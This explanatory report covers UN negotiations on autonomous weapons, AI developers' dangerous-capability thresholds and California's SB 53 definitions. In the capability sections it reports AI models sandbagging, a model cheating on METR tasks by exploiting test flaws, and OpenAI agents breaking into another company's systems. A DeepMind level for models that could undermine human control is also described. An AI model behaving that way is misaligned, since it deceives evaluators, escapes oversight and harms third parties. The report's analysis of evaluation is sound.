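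Between December and July 2026, the draft gained a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called on governments to keep these requirements. Some delegations objected that the four words were not agreed terms in the law of war and had no shared interpretation. This is an objection about meaning, and In den Bosch treated it as one. His 3 September redraft explained what each concept meant and required in this setting. The final report, adopted about a day later, contains none of the four words.

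If unclear meaning had been the whole problem, an explanation should have helped. A day may have been too short for military lawyers to check the explanation with their capitals. But Russia and the United States, which also opposed any binding treaty, were among the governments that insisted on weakening the text, so a better explanation might not have changed the result.

Human Rights Watch also objects that the final report narrows the relevant law from all international law to the law of war. In den Bosch's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be slightly broader. The narrowing matters for police and border forces. When they use an autonomous weapon outside an armed conflict, they are bound by human rights law, which allows lethal force only as a last resort.

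### One weapon under the text

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into the target. Suppose a brigade launches one that searches for air-defence radar signals. It can circle for 40 minutes over a square five kilometres on each side, and it destroys itself if it finds nothing. Ten minutes after launch, enemy jamming cuts its radio link.

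The weapon clearly seems to be autonomous under the December draft, which can still cover a weapon when a person has set the target's characteristics. Before the adoption in September, In den Bosch read out some further understandings, recorded in a United Nations transcript. Under these, a weapon is covered if soldiers choose only a class of targets, such as "air-defence radars", and the weapon picks the individual object. The result may be different if the soldiers have themselves identified a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, and send the weapon against it.

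This settles many cases but creates a new borderline one. Suppose the brigade has spotted one radar unit and launches the munition against it, but the unit drives away and another takes its place. The munition cannot distinguish between them, so it attacks a radar that no human chose.

In den Bosch's statement is clearer about weapons with two modes, such as the many drones that could attack either with or without an operator's approval of each strike. He said the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on its purpose or primary function. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore seem to be covered even if troops normally leave that mode off. Its manufacturer could not exclude it by calling it a reconnaissance drone. No delegation challenged this reading when he invited comments.

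The table applies the measures that spell out what human control means. It takes them from the December draft, which has the fullest published list.

| Measure | What it settles here | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A human assesses the legal obligations | Someone has to judge the attack | Whether a judgement at launch still holds 38 minutes later |
| Limits on the types of target | The brigade has to restrict what the munition attacks | Whether it may attack a radar that also guides civilian aircraft |
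| Limits on duration and area | The munition cannot roam freely | Whether 40 minutes and 25 square kilometres are too much |
| Limit on the number of engagements | One warhead allows one strike | How many munitions may hunt together |
| No significant change of mission without a human | It cannot decide to attack trucks instead | Whether it may extend its search by a kilometre |
| Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both | The self-destruct timer counts | Whether a timer is enough once nobody can call the weapon off |

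The ICRC acknowledged in the September debate that the measures set no precise limit on area or time. They have no numerical threshold like the eight kilograms of plutonium that nuclear inspectors use. A government lawyer can use them to check whether a weapon has a time limit, but not whether the limit is short enough. A fixed number might not help much, because forty minutes over empty desert is probably safer than four minutes over a town. Canada wanted to keep the references to context for this reason.

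The limit on the number of engagements matters for swarms, even though it looks redundant for a single munition. Under the December draft, one weapon system can combine several weapons, so 50 drones working together might count as one system. They could make 50 attacks within the same 40 minutes and the same square. The suggestions In den Bosch made at the last session left this limit out. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to restore it, and the ICRC argued that it gave useful guidance about the scale of an operation.

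The restriction on targets also became weaker. The December draft restricted use to "military objects", but the July draft no longer contained this restriction. The ICRC reads the phrase as its own proposed rule, which would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus is a lawful target only while the soldiers use it, and a weapon that identifies targets by shape cannot detect when that use ends.

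None of the measures would have stopped the brigade from sending a munition that looks for people. The ICRC asked for a ban on such weapons because it thought they would create a significant risk of unlawful killing in almost any realistic battle. A weapon that recognises soldiers might, for example, attack one who is wounded or trying to surrender. Governments that reject the ban understand the word "person" but disagree with the ICRC about whether it is acceptable for a machine to select people as targets, and a clearer definition of control would not settle that.

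The delegates disagreed most directly about what happens after launch. One proposed phrase would have required people to keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this implied constant control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody has time to intervene. The objection is strong for air-defence guns but weaker for the loitering munition, which is in the air long enough for an operator to cancel the attack if an ambulance stops beside the radar. In that case, only the jamming prevents the operator from cancelling. A text could require a way to call off slow weapons and exempt fast ones. The December draft leaves that choice to each government, because self-destruction alone would satisfy its requirement.

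### Agreement on condition that nothing changes

Several governments said they could accept the September text because it did not create duties. Portugal told the group that it was not negotiating a treaty and so could be more flexible. France made a similar point.

Türkiye went further, joining the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct control. It also maintained that every "must" in the text only reflects obligations that each state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. On Türkiye's reading, the same "must" could therefore require more of Germany, which has joined, than of Türkiye.

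In another reservation, Türkiye stated that its acceptance of the 2026 text does not mean that the text reflects settled customary law. Türkiye can point to this statement if a court ever cites the text as evidence of what governments think the law is. The reservation guards against a repeat of the Nicaragua case, in which judges treated part of the UN's 1974 definition of aggression, a recommendation, as binding customary law. Türkiye added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

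The disagreement over the list of measures was also about obligation. The ICRC insisted that all of them are necessary, even if the details vary with the weapon. Canada replied that they are neither existing nor cumulative obligations. The two could probably agree on what a time limit is and why a commander would set one, but they disagree about whether a commander who does not set one has broken a rule. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked making safeguards optional.

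Russia went furthest. At the preparatory meeting after the September session, it described human control as an important part of ensuring that weapons comply with the law, but argued that states should decide for themselves the "specific forms and methods of such control". Russia therefore accepts the term but rejects any attempt by others to define what it requires.

### The two-year mandate

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

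Governments and campaigners disagreed about whether new rules should be binding and how long the talks should take. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a year of negotiations on a binding protocol to the CCW. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations. The United States wanted non-binding guidelines and five years to write them. The conference gave the expert group two years.

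The mandate does not use the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says "develop" replaced it because some delegations objected. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes the replacement as "elaborate". The two words probably mean the same thing here, since Yeni Şafak relied on a report by the French-language Swiss broadcaster RTS.

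The 2021 mandate already told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures", according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The 2023 mandate, repeated in a United Nations (2025) document, told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The 2026 mandate is to elaborate an instrument. Over five years the verb hardly became stronger, but its object changed from measures to elements and then to the instrument itself. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

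Support for binding rules has grown a lot. These counts, from Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots (2026), Anews and Khaama Press, measure different things, so they show only a rough trend.

| Date | What states supported | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | New international law on autonomous weapons | 40 |
| August 2026 | Negotiations based on the expert group's text | More than 70 |
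| September 2026 | Moving to negotiations | 76 |
| October 2026 | A resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations | 163 |
| November 2026 | Binding rules within a fairly short time | About 100 |

The CCW has 128 members, and any of them can block a decision. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Reports disagree about France and Germany. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian, lists them with Britain, Japan and South Korea among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. It lists China, Iran and Ukraine among those that supported a protocol or were open to one. IBTimes UK, which relays the US broadcaster NPR, puts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

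Both reports could seem right because Germany's own statement left room to count it on either side. The foreign ministry told the German news site heise that it was ready to join negotiations on a binding protocol that could win consensus, but it did not rule out supporting a different mandate (reported in HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*).

### What the reluctant governments object to

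Israel is the clearest test case. It had objected to "human judgement and control" because of how others might read the phrase. The chair changed the wording in September, and Israel welcomed the change but still opposed binding rules in November. If its main problem had been the meaning of that phrase, the change should have made it more willing to be bound. The test is imperfect because Israel had other complaints about the text, including its references to international law beyond the law of war, but Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped those references too.

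The United States has consistently separated the question of meaning from the question of being bound. In 2021 it argued that a non-binding text would help clarify what international law requires, and in 2026 it proposed non-binding guidelines again. It seems willing to work on meaning for years as long as the result does not become a treaty. According to Antena 3, diplomats contrasted the American delegates, who looked for a way to reach consensus in November, with the Russians, whom they accused of acting in bad faith. More precision would probably make a treaty less attractive to Russia, because a precise rule would take away its freedom to choose its own forms of control.

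A reasonable objection to this reading is that a government may refuse to be bound because it does not know what it would be bound to. Singapore feared that a general phrase about human control might outlaw air defences that many states consider lawful. Türkiye wanted to protect functions such as navigation and self-protection that a weapon performs within limits a human has authorised. A treaty with clear exceptions could reduce these fears about how others will interpret a vague term, and so win over some hesitant governments. But in a forum where one refusal can block a treaty, greater precision would also have to win over Russia.

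The history of the term "aggression" suggested that rivals would agree on general wording more easily when it created no duties. The events of 2026 fit that prediction fairly well, although the group still needed 30 days of formal meetings over three years, as well as many informal ones. Fear of a future treaty also affected the supposedly harmless text. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. Governments that did not want a treaty had good reason to remove strict wording before anyone could use it as the starting point for negotiations.

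These thirteen years still give the optimists some support. In 2013 nobody could say whether a commander who chose an area and a class of targets in advance was in control of an autonomous weapon. In 2026 most of the governments that spoke in the debate, and the ICRC, accepted that this can be enough if the commander can anticipate and limit the effects. They also share a list of limits to consider, which a military lawyer reviewing a new weapon can use without waiting for a treaty. During the last session the UN's disarmament research institute held four workshops in which delegates applied the law of war to realistic scenarios, according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office. If governments publish their answers to cases like these, practice could settle some of the open questions about time and area.

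Supporters of a treaty could also avoid the veto by negotiating outside the CCW, as governments did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch recommended this course for autonomous weapons in 2021. Such a treaty could define "control" more precisely, and its members could meet regularly to rule on new weapons. But it would bind only the governments that joined, and Russia, the United States and Israel would probably stay out.

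## Can dangerous capability be measured well enough to fix a threshold?

Tests have shown that some AI models are far below a threshold for dangerous capability. But as models came closer, leading developers often could not tell whether one had crossed a threshold, and they responded by rewording the thresholds or by acting as if the model had crossed. They had this difficulty even though a developer can test its own model as often as it likes, which ought to make these thresholds easier to define precisely than the terms in the UN text on autonomous weapons. That text has no numbers that a military lawyer could check a weapon against.

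### From a described ability to a decision

METR is a research group that measures what AI models can do. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. Governments have begun to require such policies, and the European Union does so through its Code of Practice. OpenAI set out the steps most fully in its 2025 framework.

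1. The company describes an ability and the severe harm it could lead to.
2. It runs automated tests on each new model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have the ability.
3. If the results leave doubt, the Safety Advisory Group can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an evaluation by outsiders.
4. The group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

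The indicative scores in the second step aren't binding, because the final determination also rests on "holistic judgment". This is reasonable, because the scores are a proxy for the danger. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. A model might answer them all correctly and still be of little help to someone with no laboratory experience.

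A low score can also mislead, because the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. OpenAI therefore tests versions that rarely refuse requests, gives them good tools, and treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. These problems make it much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one.

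Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a similar process. An "alert threshold" is meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model triggers the alert but the company judges that it is still far from that level, the company may move the threshold. The framework acknowledges that assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Some clear test results still don't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that a later OpenAI model scored 76 percent in November. The models had clearly become better at hacking, but OpenAI's High threshold is about attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and neither score shows how well a model would do against a bank or a power company.

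### The current wording

The table gives the main thresholds at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic's safety reports call the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Words left to judgement |
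|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | "reasonably hardened" |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Builds zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and executes "novel strategies" from a general goal | "many", "hardened", "novel" |
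| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Significantly" helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" to get and use chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "significantly", "basic", "serious" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop a novel weapon | "functionally substitute" |
| Anthropic, AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or contributes to a doubling of the pace of AI progress | "plausible", "substantially attributable" |
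| Google DeepMind, weapons | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" | "low to medium", "severe" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add the same kind of harm | "sufficient", "high impact" |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Has made AI progress accelerate "substantially" from historical rates, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI | "substantially" |

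OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model does, so testers can set up a well-defended server and watch whether the model breaks in. Google DeepMind's describe the harm that would follow, which is closer to what people fear but harder to test. Expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack, how much the model raises their chance of success, and how much damage a success does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and that a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 to 3 percent. The additional expected harm is 10 × 0.02 × 10,000, or 2,000 deaths a year. Of these inputs, a laboratory could estimate only the change in the chance of success, and only roughly.

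CB-2 is the most carefully specified of the weapons thresholds. Anthropic explains in footnotes that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, that the experts it lacks number in the hundreds worldwide, and that the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023. These details settle many arguments about what the threshold means, but it is still hard to test. No responsible company would let a team build a new pathogen to find out whether it could, so Anthropic has to infer the answer from safer tasks.

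The companies' use of these terms won't necessarily make the legal ones clearer. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with California's statutory definition in separate documents. OpenAI also has a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, which counts "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers as a cyber risk. A model could lower those barriers for petty criminals without being able to attack a hardened target.

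### Three years of rewording

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind published four versions of its policy between May 2024 and April 2026. OpenAI published its first version in December 2023 and its second in April 2025. Some revisions made a threshold more precise, while others moved one or dropped a commitment.

| Date | Change | Effect |
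|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops treating the ability to survive and replicate online as a trigger for stronger safeguards, and makes it a trigger for more testing | Moved the line |
| October 2024 | Anthropic replaces tests named in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from the threshold | Less precise |
| March 2025 | Anthropic splits its AI research threshold into two levels | More precise |
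| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion from its framework and makes nuclear weapons and self-replication research topics | Dropped commitments |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves its ASL-3 safeguards must stop | Weakened a commitment |
| February 2026 | Anthropic limits its weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Moved the line |
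| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the lower AI research threshold and sets the higher one at a doubling of progress | Moved the line, but made the rest more precise |
| February 2026 | Anthropic stops promising to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards whatever its rivals do | Dropped a commitment |
| April 2026 | Anthropic explains that "doubling" refers to AI progress and not to researchers' productivity | More precise |
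| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm | Added a line |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites CB-2 around scarce experts | More precise, and moved the line |
| July 2026 | Anthropic decides that steady progress doesn't count as a doubling, even if AI is all that keeps it steady | More precise, but narrower |

Anthropic's first policy had more numbers than its later ones. It required the company to test every three months and leave a margin for models with six times as much effective computing, a measure that combines hardware with better methods. When the company reviewed the policy's first year, it found that one round of tests was three days late and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin (Anthropic, 2026). Its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, so it removed the number and lengthened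 the testing interval to six months. This supports the argument of Schuett and colleagues that detailed rules make little sense before people understand the risk.

OpenAI made its framework easier to apply partly by narrowing its scope. Since 2025 it has tracked an ability only if it meets five criteria, including that OpenAI can measure it. Nuclear weapons capability doesn't qualify because nobody can fully study it outside classified settings, although OpenAI thinks the harm could be considerable. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for harmful manipulation, though it calls that threshold exploratory. Someone who compares only the remaining thresholds might overestimate how much more precise OpenAI's terms have become, because OpenAI also stopped setting thresholds for some of the hardest cases.

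The rewriting of CB-2 raised the requirement for what a model must be able to do and lowered the requirement for how harmful the weapon must be. The February text, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covered models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons whose damage could go "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May, the model has to be able to replace a leading specialist, but a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 is enough. A model could therefore cross either threshold without crossing the other.

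On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its latest model had not crossed the lower AI research threshold, full automation of an entry-level researcher's work. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later its new policy dropped that threshold. The timing looks bad, but the threshold mainly addressed the danger that models might sabotage Anthropic's work, and Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on that danger. The new policy also has a separate category for sabotage and suggests that earlier thresholds may be worth adding.

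The broken link between thresholds and safeguards matters more than how the thresholds are worded. Anthropic now promises to delay a model for safety only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead, though it says it may still pause at other times. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, argues that being honest about these limits is better than making promises nobody would keep, but warns that other companies may use the change to excuse weakening their own commitments. A threshold can become clearer while less depends on it, much as governments agreed on a definition of aggression when it would bind them least.

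Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the company had "sharpened" its definitions, but they still contain words like "substantially" and "sufficient". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, another outside assessment, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability. None of the three companies' revisions gives a number for how much help to a novice is too much.

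### Acting as if a model had crossed

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI acted without settling whether a model had crossed a threshold. In May, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer show that a new model was safely below its weapons threshold. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model. OpenAI took the same approach in July, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biological risk.

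Anthropic's rules at the time encouraged this. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its ordinary safeguards only if it could show that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so doubt counted in favour of the stronger safeguards. By December 2025, OpenAI was also planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, according to Axios.

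OpenAI applied the practice to its top threshold, Critical, in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI tightened its security, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* definitively classified the model as Critical. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, with the full cyber abilities restricted to a small group.

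Precaution is easier to justify at lower thresholds, where the safeguards cost less. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the expected loss from leaving them off a model that has crossed. The safeguards are worth their cost if p × L is greater than C, that is, if p is greater than C / L. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is $10 billion. Safeguards that cost $100 million are then worthwhile if the chance that the model has crossed is more than 1 percent, while a halt in development that costs $4 billion is worthwhile only if the chance is more than 40 percent.

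Anthropic found the ASL-3 safeguards manageable, so it could give a lot of weight to doubt about whether a model needed them. The halt in development that OpenAI's 2025 framework prescribed for Critical models would probably have been a much greater burden. In August OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls, and critics have accused it of breaking its own rules. The framework did not specify whether to treat a model that might be Critical as Critical.

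Precaution settles what to do when a decision is due, but not where the threshold is. The phrase "cannot rule out" is also vague, since testers can almost never rule anything out completely. Google DeepMind nevertheless uses it to define one of its tracked levels, which a model reaches when it is stealthy and aware enough that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

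The IAEA's definition of a significant quantity uses a very similar phrase, "cannot be excluded". That wording became usable because the agency attached a figure to it, eight kilograms of plutonium, which inspectors could weigh. AI companies use their phrase without a comparable measurable quantity.

Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous also makes it hard to persuade others to act. When Anthropic (2026) explained why it had rewritten its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. The company could act on this uncertainty itself, but the evidence made "a weak external case" for asking rivals and governments to do the same. A treaty would have the same problem if some of its members saw no danger and demanded proof.

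### Four successes against five

To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025 for laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus. The main endpoint was completing the core set of tasks, which 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet-only group did.

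Those percentages represent four of 77 people in the AI group and five of 76 in the other group. One more success in the AI group would have made the groups practically equal. In a second analysis, the researchers pooled the results for individual tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could plausibly have done anything from lowering the success rate by a quarter to more than doubling it.

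OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Whether the trial suggests the models had crossed it depends on what "meaningful" means. The table treats the uncertainty as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published interval well.

| If "meaningful" means multiplying success by | Chance that the models crossed |
|---|---|
| More than 1 (any help at all) | About 85% |
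| At least 1.5 | About 40% |
| At least 2 | About 13% |
| At least 3 | About 1% |

If the cutoff were 3, nearly everyone could accept that the models were below the threshold. If it were 1.5, the definition would be just as precise, but only a larger trial could show whether the models were below it. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent on the main endpoint, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. Such a trial would be expensive but possible. Even then, researchers would need a cutoff to decide whether the models were below the threshold.

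The ratio for one task may also not be the right thing to measure. If a weapon required three independent steps and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. The trial's main endpoint should have captured such an effect, but too few people finished to provide much evidence for or against it. OpenAI's threshold also compares the model with the tools of 2021, whereas the trial's comparison group used the internet of 2025.

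The largest practical problem is that trial results go out of date. By February 2026, developers had released stronger models than the ones in the trial, which Anthropic gives as a reason such studies are ambiguous. A finding that last year's model was safe is little evidence that this year's is, but a finding of danger would still be useful because newer models are rarely less capable.

### One model, three time horizons

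A trial of novices is slow and has few participants. Automated tests avoid both problems, but testers still have to decide what counts as success. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ranging from 11.3 hours to more than 270. The model had cheated on some tasks, and the result depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

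Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It succeeds legitimately four times, fails three times, and gets a passing score three times by exploiting a flaw in the test. The same ten attempts give a success rate of 40 percent if testers count cheating as failure, which puts 20 hours beyond the model's horizon. The rate is 70 percent if they count cheating as success, and 57 percent (four out of seven) if they discard the three cheating attempts.

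A legislature might define a dangerous model as one with a time horizon of at least 40 hours, a normal working week. The lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is well below that limit, and the highest is nearly seven times the limit.

This dispute resembles the one over how aviation engineers count failure conditions, and a convention could settle it too. But the right convention depends on the purpose of the measurement. An employer who wants to know how much work a model can do should count cheating as failure. Someone who worries about hacking may want to count it as evidence of ability, since a model that breaks a test has found and exploited a weakness in a computer system. A regulator could require a separate figure for each purpose and fix the scoring rule before the test, so that it at least knows what each figure measures.

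### Counting a doubling

The companies reply that measurement is young. Anthropic says the science of evaluation is not yet good enough to give definitive answers, and it hopes its recommendations will become more specific over time. This reply is partly fair, because the companies have been at this for only three years, whereas the FAA has spent decades working on the term "extremely improbable". Larger trials and agreed scoring rules would remove some of the uncertainty.

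Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the best attempt so far to replace a vague term with a measurable quantity. In October 2024 the company used the phrase "dramatic acceleration", which appears in AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. The February 2026 policy redefined the threshold as a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and that doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. In April Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress.

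Under the July version, the company considers the threshold crossed through acceleration if two conditions hold.

- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is the higher of two rates without significant help from AI, namely the rate it would expect and the fastest that it has seen over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

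In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing each year and their methods become three times as efficient, so effective computing grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. The rate of progress has therefore doubled if effective computing grows about 81-fold in a single year.

The first condition can be measured in principle, but the policy doesn't specify which measure of capability determines whether it is met. It gives effective compute only as an example. An index of test scores could show a different rate of progress, especially once models get nearly everything right and their scores have little room to rise.

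The second condition is harder. Suppose effective computing grows 81-fold in a year because computing and efficiency each grow ninefold. Anthropic bought the extra computing with investors' money. The gain in efficiency might have come from AI systems doing research, from newly hired human researchers, or from experiments that only the extra computing made possible. To separate these causes, Anthropic would have to know how fast it would have progressed without AI, and it can't repeat the year to find out. It could withhold AI from some research teams and compare them with the rest, but the teams share ideas and code, and a company racing its competitors would be reluctant to slow down its own staff.

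In its July revision, Anthropic considered a case in which AI progress would have fallen to half its old rate because easy discoveries had run out, but AI systems doing research kept it steady. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress from what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and here the trend may simply continue. That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means that a company could depend on AI for half its progress without crossing it. Anthropic acknowledged in the same revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

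Other companies have drawn the line elsewhere. If AI tripled the pace of progress for a year, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's test for Critical self-improvement, which requires a fivefold speed-up. The same model might still pass OpenAI's alternative test, which requires a "superhuman" research agent. Google DeepMind requires only a "substantial" acceleration, so a tripling would presumably qualify. Anthropic's test for replacing its researchers also allows costs within a factor of five, while Google DeepMind's requires roughly comparable costs. A system that did the work at four times the cost could therefore meet Anthropic's test but not Google DeepMind's.

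These disagreements would remain even with perfect measurement, because they are about how much acceleration is too much. Anthropic would also have to judge how fast it is progressing, and why, from records that outsiders mostly can't see. It could make the first half of the test checkable by naming an index and publishing the baseline before the next models arrive. For the second half, someone would still have to decide how much of a doubling is due to AI. Anthropic currently makes that decision, and it would also bear the consequences of finding that the test was met.

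## Do statutory definitions with numbers catch the events they were written for?

The leading AI companies have not put a number on how much help to an attacker is too much. California's legislators put numbers on the harm instead, and their law had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. The state concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in, although the legislators had named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among their reasons for passing the law. That outcome was due partly to the law's figures for deaths and damage, and partly to some vague words in the definition and changes that legislators had made ten months earlier.

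### From "mass casualties" to fifty people

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties".

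Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting to how it selected models rather than to its definition of harm. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought this "could give the public a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, followed it with SB 53 the next year. A July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), describes a draft that defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. By September the threshold for deaths and injuries had fallen to 50 people. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), gives no reason for the change. It lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, but lowering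 this threshold broadened it. The figure of 50 therefore has no published derivation like the one behind aviation's one-in-a-billion figure.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million, adjusted for inflation | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
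| Adding up several events | A series of cyberattacks counts together | A "scheme, or course of conduct" counts together | Only a single incident counts |
| Model that helps human hackers | Covered if it gives precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure | Covered if it assists in a cyberattack | Covered only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Unlisted kinds of harm | Covered if comparably severe | Not covered | Not covered |

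The less visible changes probably matter more than the change in the number of people. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to help it hack 60 companies and steals $20 million from each, or $1.2 billion in all. The July draft would have covered this because the thefts form one scheme and the model assisted in them. Under the enacted law, each theft is arguably a separate incident, and the gang is directing the model. The case could fall outside the definition for both reasons, even though the dollar figure did not change.

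Other states copied California's wording. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk is identical to California's (Gluck, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). An earlier version of the act would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in causing it. The final version uses California's looser phrase, "materially contribute". Illinois followed with SB 315, and all three laws define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Developers therefore have only one definition of the term to learn, but any gap in it applies in all three states.

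### The words beside the numbers

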